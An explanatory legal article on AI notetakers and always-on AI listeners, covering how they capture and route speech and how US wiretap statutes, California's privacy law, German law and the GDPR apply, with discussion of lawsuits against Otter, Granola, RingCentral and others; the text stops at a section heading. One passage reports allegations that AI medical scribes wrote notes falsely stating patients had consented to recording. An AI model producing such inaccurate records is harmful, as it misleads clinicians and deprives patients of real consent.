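# Legal limits on AI agents that listen continuously to conversations

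## How AI notetakers and monitors listen, and what the law asks about them

An AI notetaker is software that transcribes and summarises meetings. It is the most familiar kind of AI listener, meaning any software that captures live human speech and transcribes or analyses it. Businesses also use AI listeners to analyse customer calls, and some people wear them. A permanent monitor is an AI listener that runs all the time, not just during a particular meeting or call. Wiretap statutes, rules on monitoring employees, and data protection law limit these products in the United States and Europe. Legislators wrote much of this law with other technology in mind. The main US wiretap statute, the Wiretap Act, dates from 1968, and Congress extended it to electronic communications in 1986.

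On 24 February 2025, Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, joined a Zoom call on which another participant was using the notetaker made by Otter.ai, a Californian transcription company. Brewer had no Otter account. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed that August, alleges that Otter never asked for Brewer's consent, and that Brewer had no reason to suspect that the company itself, rather than the account holder, would obtain and keep the conversation.

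According to the complaint against Otter, its notetaker by default asked the host for permission if the host had no Otter account, and asked nobody else. If the host had linked an Otter account to Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, the notetaker could join without asking anyone. Otter offered an email notice before meetings, but account holders had to switch it on. These are allegations, but other people have described similar experiences. NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reports that Reddit users complained that Otter joined their meetings automatically through linked work calendars. *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026) describes a Carleton College faculty member who learned only from an email that Otter had been in a Google Meet call.

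Otter reported more than 25 million users worldwide in March 2025. That figure leaves out people like Brewer who speak on transcribed calls without opening an account, so Otter has probably processed the speech of many more people.

### Four ways to capture a conversation

The notetaker on Brewer's call was a bot, a program that joins a meeting as if it were another person and sends the sound to the company that supplies it while people talk. Bots are fairly easy to spot because they usually appear in the list of participants. Read.ai, a competitor of Otter, also lets any participant stop the recording, according to Brewer's lawyers. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes an experimental agent that listens to Zoom discussions and speaks up in them, relies heavily on this visibility. The agent has its own name and video tile, and the paper treats a person who joins the meeting after disclosure as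 having consented. That is a generous reading of consent, because people can't learn from a name in a list where the sound goes afterwards.

Software on one participant's own device does the same job without a bot. Granola, a notetaking app, captures the user's microphone and whatever sound the computer is playing, so it works with any calling service. Transcription starts only after the user clicks into a note, and moving green bars show the user that it is running. Other people on the call see nothing unless the user has switched on a chat message or a video watermark, both of which are off by default, according to *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg of a lawsuit against the company. The app looks for signs that the call has ended and stops after fifteen minutes without new sound, but Granola warns that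 it may go on transcribing if people hang up and keep talking. Two calls in a row can also end up as one transcript. A tool meant for a single meeting can therefore accidentally become something like a continuous monitor for a time.

The meeting platform can also do the listening itself, so that no extra participant joins the call and the company that carries the conversation also transcribes it. According to Zoom's *AI Companion Security and Privacy*, an administrator enables the AI functions, the host turns them on for a particular meeting, and participants then see a notice of which ones are active. Google has similarly built its Gemini models into Google Meet, and *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) discusses a lawsuit in which users allege that Google turned these features on by default.

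AI tools also listen to phone calls. According to a lawsuit summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), software from Invoca records consumers who call Invoca's corporate clients. In another case that Bleicher and Landis cover, a woman alleges that she called a Chipotle restaurant and the other speaker was a voice agent made by SoundHound, which transcribed her words and took her name and card number.

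The last kind of AI listener uses a microphone in a room or on a person. Microsoft offers an agent called Facilitator for meeting rooms. Someone signed in to Teams scans a code with a phone, the room's display shows that the agent is listening, and people in the room can mute the microphone. Portable recorders have no such display. They can sit on a table or in a pocket, record offline and upload the sound later, according to PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026), so blocking every bot on the company network does not stop them. Amazon sells a wearable called Bee that processes conversations as they happen without storing the audio. In a proposed class action covered in Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, a user of Meta's smart glasses alleges that they recorded conversations although the user never spoke the trigger words.

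Wearables can pick up the speech of people who are not in a meeting and have no participant list to check. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants built for one user affect other people, collects proposals for these bystanders: a visible sign of whether the device is recording, a way to opt out, and disclosure of whether processing happens on the device or elsewhere.

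### Where the sound goes

The first steps are capture and transcription, and the number of companies involved varies by product. Otter's bot sends the audio directly to Otter. Granola sends it from the user's computer to an outside transcription company, and Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* lists Deepgram and Assembly as examples. On computers, Granola sends the audio in real time and keeps none of it, but its mobile app may hold a temporary copy until the meeting ends. Zoom has the audio from the start when its own functions are used.

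Next the software works out who said what, which engineers call diarisation. This is fairly easy on a video call, because each participant has a separate audio stream. *Jarvis* notes that it is much harder in a shared room. Software can separate speakers without identifying them. Granola falls back on the labels "Me" and "Them", and Microsoft's room agent names only the person who scanned the code and calls the others Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and so on.

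To recognise the same speaker across meetings, an AI notetaker usually needs a voiceprint, a numerical profile of a voice that can identify the speaker. Microsoft Teams builds one from a person's speech over a couple of meetings, but only after that person opts in. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* states that the company holds the profile on behalf of the employer, deletes it after a year without use, and does not train models on it. Other vendors face accusations of skipping the opt-in. Plaintiffs allege that Otter uses voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, and plaintiffs in Illinois make a similar claim against Fireflies.ai, another notetaker company. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports a concern that a leaked voiceprint could do real damage because some banks accept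 a voice as proof of identity.

A language model then turns the transcript into a summary, a list of tasks or answers to questions. The model often belongs to another company. Granola and Zoom both use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a remark on a Granola call may pass through the app's vendor, a transcription supplier and a model provider before anyone reads the notes. Zoom's *Data Governance and Privacy* states that outside model providers are contractually barred from retaining customer content, with narrow exceptions for safety purposes such as detecting child abuse material. Zoom also offers some customers a version that runs only on models it hosts itself.

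Where an AI listener's notes are stored depends mostly on who switched it on. Microsoft puts Facilitator's notes in the personal cloud folder of the user who started it, and Zoom stores summaries in the location of the meeting's host. Zoom administrators can have the transcript deleted once the summary exists, but participants can still keep their own copies. Guests have no say in these settings. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns that some terms of service let the provider and its suppliers access the transcripts, which matters for legal privilege as well as privacy.

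The vendors differ most in how they reuse customers' data. Zoom does not train models on customers' audio, video or chat. Granola trains on anonymised data unless the user opts out, and leaves training off by default for enterprise customers. Otter's privacy policy, as quoted in Brewer's complaint, allows training on audio stripped of identifying details and on transcripts that may contain personal information. Deleting data after training does not remove it from the model, since Granola's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg, states that data cannot be extracted once training is complete. Only the account holder can opt out, not the other people on the call.

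### Purposes, and four questions

People use AI listeners mainly for transcription, which gives participants a record; security, which means listening for threats, fraud or information leaks; and oversight, which means checking how people do their work or whether a business is following the rules. One recording can serve more than one of these purposes. For example, Zoom's "smart recordings" function turns a cloud recording into highlights and next steps, but also produces coaching metrics on how the conversation went. A participant's consent to notes may not cover those metrics.

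Most legal disputes depend on four questions: who is listening, who agreed, for what purpose, and what is kept. Brewer's call shows how hard these can be to answer. The listener might be the account holder, using Otter as a tool, or Otter itself, and the lawsuit largely depends on which. The account holder agreed, but Brewer says he did not. The purposes were to produce meeting notes and to train Otter's models. Otter's policy allows storage for as long as its purposes require, and ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that one of those purposes, training, has no real end date.

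### Three kinds of law

Wiretap statutes prohibit interception, which means acquiring the contents of a communication while it is taking place. "Contents" means the substance of what people say, not the fact that they spoke or for how long. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one participant consents, while the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent. CIPA has separate offences covering communications in transit (section 631), confidential conversations (section 632), and calls that involve mobile or cordless phones (section 632.7). These statutes set no general limit on how long a private company may keep what it lawfully intercepts.

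Individuals can sue under both statutes, and mostly do so through class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Brewer proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose conversations Otter's notetaker had captured since August 2023, apart from account holders and the hosts who had authorised it. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case, which the judge decides by assuming that the plaintiff's allegations are true. So when a federal court in California refused to dismiss the CIPA claim against Invoca in November 2025, it did not find that Invoca had broken the law. Plaintiffs can lose at this stage for reasons that have little to do with wiretapping. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the suit over Gemini because the users had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed,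 and so lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. They have since amended their complaint.

Employment rules apply because one person works for another, and they tend to require the employer to follow a procedure. New York employers must give new staff written notice if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. German employers need the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, before they introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Individual consent carries less weight because employees can hardly refuse the person who pays them. These rules generally don't protect a customer on the same call. They also fit badly when the employee owns the recorder. Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *The Walls Have Ears* describes staff devices that can capture disciplinary meetings and job interviews, often without the employer's knowledge.

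Data protection law applies for as long as anyone holds the information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any use of personal data needs a stated purpose and a legal basis, which may be consent or something else, and nobody may keep the data longer than the purpose requires. These duties depend on role. The controller, which decides why and how to use the data, is typically the company whose employee switches on the notetaker. The processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf, is typically the vendor. A vendor that trains its own models on the transcripts does so for its own purpose, which makes it a controller for that use. A recording that no wiretap statute forbids can still break the GDPR, for example if a company keeps it for years without needing it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but Illinois's biometric privacy statute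 comes close for voiceprints, requiring notice, a written release and a retention policy.

These laws reflect five views about permission, and a single country may apply several at once. The most permissive is that one participant's consent is enough, because anyone who speaks to another person takes the risk that the other person will keep a record. A second is that everyone in the conversation must agree. Many US workplace rules are based on a third view, that employers may listen if they give notice. European data protection law requires listening to be necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it, regardless of what anyone has signed. The strictest view is that some uses should be banned even with consent, and the EU already prohibits most systems that infer employees' emotions from their voices.

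## The view that one participant's agreement is enough

Vendors and many of their users argue that anyone who takes part in a conversation may remember it, repeat it to a friend or write it down afterwards without the others' permission, and that an AI notetaker does the same thing more accurately. On this view, a person who objects to an accurate record mostly wants to be able to deny later what they said, and the law has little reason to protect that wish. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Lopez v. United States* (1963), where an innkeeper had offered a bribe to a tax agent carrying a pocket recorder. The Court held that anyone who makes such an offer takes the risk that the other person will reproduce it accurately, from memory or from a machine.

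Recording can also protect the weaker side. An employee whose manager bullies them in private, or a customer disputing what a salesperson promised, is unlikely to get the other person's permission to record.

Otter.ai has made a version of this argument in court. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the company maintains that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. Granola goes further. On its website, as quoted in the lawsuit described in PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*, it argues that visible bots change how people behave in client calls and interviews, so the best assistant stays unannounced. Visible bots probably do change behavior, but this counts against Granola, because people who would speak differently if they knew about the recording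 evidently care about it.

The comparison with memory is weakest when a vendor receives the conversation, because a person's own notes don't normally give another company a copy to use for itself. But federal law lets a participant bring in an outside listener.

### What the Wiretap Act prohibits and permits

The Wiretap Act makes it unlawful to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication, to try to do so, or to procure someone else to do so. The ban on procuring lets a plaintiff sue both the business that switched on an AI listener and the listener's vendor. The Act protects speech in a room, as an oral communication, only if the speakers expect that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation.

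Interception is a crime, and section 2520 also lets the people affected sue. A court can award each of them the largest of three amounts: $10,000, $100 for every day of the violation, or their actual losses plus the violator's profits. The daily amount exceeds $10,000 only after a hundred days, so it matters mainly for permanent monitors. Class actions multiply these amounts. The proposed nationwide class in the Granola case contains millions of people, according to the complaint's estimate, and an award of $10,000 to each of one million people would total $10 billion.

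Most AI listeners in the United States rely on section 2511(2)(d) of the Act, which allows a party to a communication to intercept it or to agree in advance to someone else intercepting it. One party's consent is a complete defence, as Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit Based on In Transit Requirement* (2025) explains. In that suit, the hotels had agreed to let a technology company collect data about their customers' reservations, so the federal claim failed even though the customer who sued had not agreed. California courts often consider whether a vendor is its customer's tool or a separate listener. This matters less under the federal Act, because a separate listener is also lawful if one participant agreed to it.

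Interception under the Act requires a device, and section 2510(5)(a)(ii) excludes devices that "a provider of wire or electronic communication service" uses in the ordinary course of its business. If the exclusion applies, no interception has taken place, so the provider doesn't need anyone's consent.

### *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*

Megan Lisota phoned a dental clinic several times over two years to ask about appointments. The clinic belonged to Tru Family Dental, a chain that leaves its non-clinical work to Heartland Dental. Heartland had moved the clinics it supports onto a phone system from RingCentral, whose software transcribed calls as they happened, summarised them and analysed the speakers' tone for signs of emotion. Heartland used the software to sort callers and spot missed chances to book appointments. In July 2025 Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral under the Wiretap Act,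 alleging that she did not know RingCentral was listening.

On 13 January 2026, Lindsay Jenkins, a federal trial judge in northern Illinois, ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026). The companies first argued that Lisota lacked standing. A privacy injury is concrete enough for federal court if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Jenkins rejected a comparison with publicising someone's private life, because RingCentral had at most passed transcripts back to the people who took the calls, much as a mailing company handles its clients' letters. But the judge accepted a comparison with intrusion upon seclusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way, because wiretapping is a classic example of it. Lisota therefore had standing to sue over the secret transcription. She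 didn't have to show that she would win an intrusion claim, only that she had suffered the same kind of harm.

Lisota still lost because of the exclusion for communication providers. Courts read the exclusion's phrase "ordinary course of its business" in two ways. The broad reading, which the companies preferred, covers anything a provider does for a legitimate business purpose. Lisota's narrower reading requires a link between the interception and the provider's ability to deliver its service. Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the narrow test, so there was no need to choose between them.

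Lisota argued that a dental office can make and receive calls without AI analysis. Jenkins instead considered the product RingCentral sells, an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcripts and summaries, which cannot work unless the software listens. Lisota also objected that RingCentral used patients' calls to refine its algorithms for other customers. Jenkins considered this at least incidental to the phone service because it improves the service. Earlier courts had refused to apply the exclusion to Google and Facebook when they scanned private messages to target advertising. Jenkins distinguished those cases, reasoning that advertising only pays for a service, whereas training helps maintain it.

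If the product as sold determines what is ordinary, a provider can widen its own exclusion by building more listening into what it sells. Lisota's amended complaint, filed on 3 February, tried to get around this reasoning by alleging that the AI tools were a separate, optional product and not a core part of the phone service, according to Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026). She also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion and alleged that RingCentral trained its own models on patients' calls.

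On 24 July Jenkins dismissed the suit again, this time with prejudice, because Lisota had already had a chance to amend it, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. This means she cannot file it again. Lisota had argued that the companies' reading would leave the exclusion without any limiting principle. Jenkins replied that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists", as quoted in Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

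*Lisota* is one trial judge's decision, and it helps only some vendors. The judge accepted that RingCentral was a communication provider because it carries phone calls. Zoom and Google could make the same argument about the AI functions in their own meeting services. Otter and Granola transcribe calls that other companies carry, so they would find the exclusion harder to use and would have to rely mainly on their customers' consent. The exclusion limits only the federal claim. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect that plaintiffs may therefore prefer to sue where a state wiretap statute, such as California's, gives them a second claim.

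### When the purpose is a crime or a tort

Since 1968, one-party consent has not protected a person who intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue. The original bill did not include this exception. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of a hospital group that patients had sued, Senator Hart proposed it after objecting that people could secretly record a conversation to blackmail the other person or steal business secrets.

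Tarra Chamberlain's lawsuit against Granola tries to apply this exception to an AI notetaker. Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, had never used Granola or agreed to its terms (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026, *The Wave Continues to Build*). She alleges that Granola captured her speech on Teams or Zoom calls through another participant's computer. That participant presumably consented by running the app, which would normally end the federal claim. So she argues in her complaint, filed on 30 July 2026, that Granola also broke California's all-party consent statute and other laws, and that these violations cancel the user's consent, as Bleicher and Landis explain. If the court accepts this argument, a breach of state law becomes a federal violation as well.

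A lot of money depends on this step. Barnes & Thornburg notes that if the federal claim fails, a plaintiff from Florida would have only California statutes left, making it considerably harder to represent people nationwide.

Defendants reply that the argument is circular, because California prohibits the recording itself, and recording people can hardly be Granola's purpose for recording them. The Chamber argues that if any illegality in the recording were enough to trigger the exception, the one-party rule that Congress chose would in effect become an all-party rule in every state that requires everyone's consent.

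The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in Chamberlain's case, accepted a similar argument in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999). An ABC reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic service and secretly taped conversations with co-workers. The co-workers argued that the taping was itself a tort, but the court required that the taping be done in order to commit some further crime or tort. In March 2026 another court took the same approach in a suit against the healthcare provider PeaceHealth. It required a tortious act "separate and secondary to the acquisition of the information", according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026).

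Plaintiffs therefore do better when they can point to something the vendor did with the words afterwards. The people suing Otter allege that it captured their speech to train its models for profit, which they call intrusion upon seclusion and conversion, the tort of taking or using someone else's property, as the law firm MoFo explains. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee, in the same federal district as the Granola case, allowed the federal wiretap claim against Otter to continue, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* reports that Lee found the tortious-purpose theory plausible. A day earlier, Barnes & Thornburg had called the tortious-purpose exception a significant hurdle for Chamberlain.

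Lee's order does not bind the judge in Chamberlain's case, and it decides only that the allegations are plausible. The theory also has weak points. People don't obviously own the remarks they make in a meeting, so it is doubtful that training on them counts as conversion. Granola also says it anonymises the data before training. It is also unclear whose purpose counts, because the customer wants notes and the vendor may also want training data. The relevant purpose under the Act is that of the interception, which is probably the vendor's, since its software does the capturing.

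Defendants also argue that they act to make money, not to commit a tort. Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime-Tort Exception* (2025) reports that a Massachusetts federal court accepted this argument in June 2025, in a suit over tracking tools on Cape Cod Healthcare's website. But the appeal judges who heard the case in April 2026 questioned the company's lawyer sceptically, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Purpose’ Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes two suits against data companies in California in which Judge Illston had already used the exception to override one party's consent. The case in which the Chamber filed its brief raises the question in the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the court that decided *Lisota*. The trial judge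 in the Chamber's case had held that any legal violation was enough to get around one-party consent, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) has urged the appeal court to apply the exception.

The argument based only on California's statute looks weak after *Sussman*. The argument based on model training is stronger, but it applies only to vendors that reuse the conversations they capture. A plaintiff would have a much weaker case against a company like Zoom, which does not train models on its customers' conversations, even if some people on the call did not know the software was running.

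### After the consenting participant leaves

Suppose a manager agrees to have a permanent monitor in a meeting room, talks to two visitors there, and then leaves to take a call while the visitors keep talking. The federal rule is satisfied while the manager is in the conversation, because one party has consented. Once the manager leaves, the visitors are having their own conversation. Consent must come from a party, and the *Lisota* opinion cites earlier decisions that define a party as someone who takes part in the conversation. On the text of the Act, the manager's agreement therefore no longer covers what the monitor hears. The justification for one-party consent, that a participant could have remembered or written down what was said, also no longer applies, because the manager wasn't there to hear it.

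RingCentral's defence is unlikely to help, since a microphone on the wall does not carry anyone's calls. Employers have their own exceptions, but these belong to a different view of permission. The monitor's owner might argue that the interception was unintentional, which could work for someone who forgot to close an app, but probably not for a company that installed a device to run all the time. Notice is a better defence, because visitors who keep talking after seeing a sign or light showing that the microphone is on may have given implied consent, or may no longer have a justified expectation that nobody is listening.

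An employer could also ask all its staff to agree in advance. Federal one-party consent would then cover every conversation in the room that included at least one of them, but not a conversation between two visitors, or between a courier and a cleaner from an outside firm. It is less clear that the employer can instead consent on its staff's behalf by signing the vendor's contract. *Lisota* raised a similar problem. If the clinic's own staff had answered the phone, the companies would have needed the clinic's consent, and their only basis for claiming it was a chain of contracts from the clinic to Heartland and from Heartland to RingCentral. Jenkins declined to decide whether that was enough.

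## The view that everyone in the conversation must agree

People choose their words partly by who is listening. Someone who complains about a boss to a friend accepts that the friend might repeat it, but would speak differently if the boss were on the line. On this view, speakers are entitled to choose their audience, and another participant can't make that choice for them by letting in a listener they don't know about.

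In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the Supreme Court of California applied this reasoning to an extension telephone. Richard Ribas's ex-wife had come to doubt their divorce settlement. According to his complaint, she phoned him from Joan Clark's place of business and asked Clark to listen on another handset. Clark later testified at an arbitration hearing about what Ribas had admitted. Under a one-party rule, the ex-wife's consent would have made the listening lawful, but the court let Ribas sue Clark. The court agreed that anyone who confides in another person risks betrayal, but it saw a substantial difference between that person repeating the words later and an "unannounced second auditor" hearing them as they are spoken, whether that auditor is a person or a machine.

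A notetaker that streams a call to its vendor closely resembles Clark listening on the extension, unless the vendor counts as a tool of the participant who invited the notetaker. The distinction also weakens the comparison with memory that persuaded the US Supreme Court in *Lopez*. Ribas's ex-wife could always have repeated what he told her, and he could have disputed her account, but Clark was a second witness to the call whom he had not chosen to speak to.

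Requiring everyone's agreement makes it harder for the weaker side to gather proof. The Supreme Court of California's *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) describes Christopher Coulter, a bank employee who had complained of harassment and secretly recorded conversations with 11 colleagues. He lost in court because the colleagues had not agreed. California does let a participant record secretly to gather evidence of extortion, bribery or a violent felony, as the same court's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) notes, but most workplace bullying is none of these. The difficulty of gathering proof is probably the best argument against an all-party rule, though legislators could remove much of it by widening the exceptions.

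### Three California offences

Before 1967, California allowed people to record a phone call if one participant consented. CIPA replaced that rule, and three of its offences matter most for AI listeners.

Section 631 covers anyone who taps a phone line, or who tries to learn the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. It also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the eavesdropper, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). A caller can therefore sue the restaurant or clinic that hired an AI vendor as well as the vendor. But section 631 does not apply to a participant who secretly records their own call, so the caller usually has to show that the vendor is an outsider.

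Section 632 applies to participants and outsiders alike. It prohibits using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication", by phone or in person, without everyone's consent. Because it covers in-person conversations, it is the most important of the three for wall-mounted microphones and wearables. A first offence can bring a fine of $2,500 per violation or a prison sentence. The section, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), also generally bars courts and public agencies from admitting the recording as evidence, except to prove the violation itself. An employer that secretly transcribes a meeting in California would struggle to use the transcript against an employee there.

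In *Flanagan*, the Supreme Court of California held that a conversation can be confidential even if nothing in it is secret. Michael Flanagan's stepmother had fitted a voice-activated recorder to the phone at home, and it taped his calls to his father, some of which were about directions or the time of a visit. California's appeal courts had disagreed about whether such calls were confidential. Some asked whether the speaker reasonably expected the content to stay secret, while others asked whether the speaker reasonably expected that nobody was listening in or recording. The Supreme Court chose the second test, so a routine planning meeting is confidential if the people in it reasonably believe that no one is listening in or recording.

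This test could gradually weaken as AI notetakers become more common, because it becomes less reasonable to expect a meeting without one. In *Kearney*, a lower court had suggested that clients of stockbrokers know, or should know, that brokers record their calls. The Supreme Court of California was not persuaded. It reasoned that Californians are used to hearing an announcement when a business records a call, so they may take silence to mean that nobody is recording. That argument depends on most recorders announcing themselves, so it would be weaker if notetakers usually joined unannounced.

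Courts generally presume that emails and chats are not confidential under section 632 because the sender knows that writing leaves a record, according to *SB 690* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A notetaker that collects both the speech and the typed chat of a meeting may therefore violate section 632 only by collecting the speech.

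Section 632.7 covers calls that involve mobile or cordless phones, even if the conversation isn't confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021). Legislators added it in 1992 because outsiders could easily pick up such calls by radio. A lower court had read it as covering only those outsiders, but in *Smith v. LoanMe* the California Supreme Court held that it also binds the people on the call, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains. The section applies more clearly to a customer ordering food from a mobile phone than to a Zoom meeting on a laptop.

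### Five thousand dollars per violation

Anyone injured by a breach of these sections can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. Under the current text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), they can claim even if they lost nothing.

Suppose a consultant in San Diego joins a client's planning meeting every week, and the client's notetaker records it without telling anyone. After a year the consultant could claim $260,000 for 52 violations at $5,000 each. If three other outsiders also attend every meeting without being told, the four claims total $1.04 million. The federal Wiretap Act would normally give the consultant only its $10,000 minimum for the same meetings, even if one-party consent did not defeat the claim.

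The sum assumes that each meeting is a separate violation. The *Flanagan* jury awarded $5,000 for each of 24 calls, or $120,000. The trial judge cut this to a single $5,000, partly because several calls about the same subject seemed like one violation. The appeal court disagreed and allowed $5,000 for each confidential call, but found only two. The Supreme Court of California sent the case back to the appeal court to reconsider under the wider definition of confidential, without deciding how to count violations. The argument for counting each meeting is now stronger, because the statute quoted in *Kearney* in 2006 offered simply $5,000, while the current version adds "per violation". A court might still reduce a very large total as an excessive fine.

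### Other states, Germany and calls between them

Most US states allow recording with one participant's consent. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California, relying on a law review article, counted 11 states that require everyone's consent. Lists of these states differ because some statutes treat phone calls and face-to-face conversations differently. Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington usually appear alongside California. Nevada requires everyone's consent for phone calls but not for conversations in person, while Oregon does roughly the opposite. The rules also vary in strictness. Massachusetts, for example, prohibits secret recording, so a recorder that everyone knows about is generally lawful there.

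In Germany, Section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without authority, which normally means without that person's consent. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine, and the ban applies even to people taking part in the conversation. The section also prohibits using such a recording or passing it on, and using an eavesdropping device to listen to private speech not meant for the listener. The ban on recording concerns sound, so an app that turns speech into text without keeping the audio might avoid it, but even a temporary audio copy could violate it.

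People on the same call are often subject to different laws. Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy worked in California and could exercise their WorldCom stock options only through the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney. They dealt by phone with its Atlanta office. During a dispute over the advice they had received, they learned that the office had been taping clients' calls. Georgia allows recording with one participant's consent, but California doesn't.

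The Supreme Court of California decided that California and Georgia each had a genuine interest in applying their own law, then asked which state's interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. If California's law did not apply, any company could avoid it by moving its phone staff elsewhere, and local businesses would be at a disadvantage. Applying California's law would do Georgia little harm, because companies there could still record every call as long as they told Californian clients at the start. The court compared secret recording from another state to shooting someone in California from across the Nevada border.

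The court let Kearney and Levy seek an order against future recording but refused them damages for past calls, because a business could reasonably have believed before the 2006 ruling that Georgia's law applied. That belief has been much harder to justify since then.

The brokerage also argued that the federal Wiretap Act overrides stricter state rules, but the court held that Congress had set a minimum and left states free to go further. The court left open the constitutional objection that California's rule might burden interstate business too heavily if a company could not follow it without changing how it treats people elsewhere. This objection may be stronger for an AI notetaker than it was for the brokerage. A broker usually knows where a client lives, but a host may not know that one of twelve people on a video call is in Los Angeles that day. The obvious solution is to tell everyone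 on every call about the notetaker, which would be fairly easy for the host but would give the strictest state a good deal of influence over the others.

### What counts as agreement

Staying on the line after a clear notice usually counts as agreement. According to the *Kearney* opinion, a business that adequately tells everyone at the start that it will record doesn't break section 632, and anyone who objects can decline to continue. So California's all-party rule often works in practice as a rule about announcements. This seems fair for someone ordering a pizza, who can call another restaurant, but much less so for a patient or a junior employee, who may be worse off for leaving. In meetings, a person who joins late misses a spoken announcement, but a notice that appears on each person's screen as they join solves this.

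The content of the notice matters too. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the suit over the Chipotle call, the caller heard that the call "will be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis, she considers the notice inadequate because it did not disclose that an AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. She is suing in a California state court under all three CIPA sections.

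Her argument is probably stronger under section 631 than under sections 632 and 632.7. A caller who has just been told about a recording can hardly expect not to be recorded, so the call may not be confidential under section 632. Under section 632.7, staying on the line looks like consent to the recording. But section 631 is about who learns the contents, and someone who agrees that Chipotle may keep a recording has not obviously agreed that SoundHound may study it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal court reasoned similarly about website tracking in *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), holding that visitors who share their internet address with a website do not necessarily consent to sharing it with the tracking companies the site uses.

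In a similar suit, a woman who phoned in a pizza order alleges that software from ConverseNow, which supplies voice assistants to restaurants including Domino's, recorded her name, address and card details without her knowledge. In August 2025 Judge Illston allowed her claims under sections 631 and 632 to proceed, as Zullo and Knisely report in *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*. The case doesn't settle the question in *Thompson*, where the caller had heard a notice. Farley and Saladrigas still warn businesses that the standard line about recording may not be enough when an outside company analyses the call as it happens. Naming the vendor and its purpose would add one sentence to the announcement.

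Vendors of notetakers often rely on their customers to get consent. In its privacy policy, as quoted in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, Otter asks account holders to make sure they have permission from co-workers, friends and others. Brewer's complaint alleges that Otter is handing its own legal duty to its customers. CIPA requires the consent of all parties, so a host can pass on a request for consent but can't consent for the guests. If the host never asks them, they haven't consented. A vendor might reply that it never intended to record anyone without permission, since its terms told the host to get it. That argument would be more persuasive if the product asked guests for consent by default, which Otter's allegedly did not.

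Two lawsuits over medical visits raise a different problem, that of proving consent was given. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, both in California state courts, patients allege that AI tools recorded their appointments without consent. Farley and Saladrigas report that the patients also allege the tools' notes falsely stated that they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If this is true, the notes are worse than no record, because a hospital checking its files would wrongly conclude that the patients had consented.

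This could happen without the software mishearing anything. A clinic's template might add the consent sentence to every note, or a language model might add it because such notes usually contain it. The allegations don't establish either explanation. But a consent line that the AI listener writes itself is poor evidence that anyone asked for consent. A recording of the patient saying yes would be better evidence, but the tool would already have to be listening to capture it. A form or a tap on a screen before the appointment avoids both problems.

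### Written permission for voiceprints

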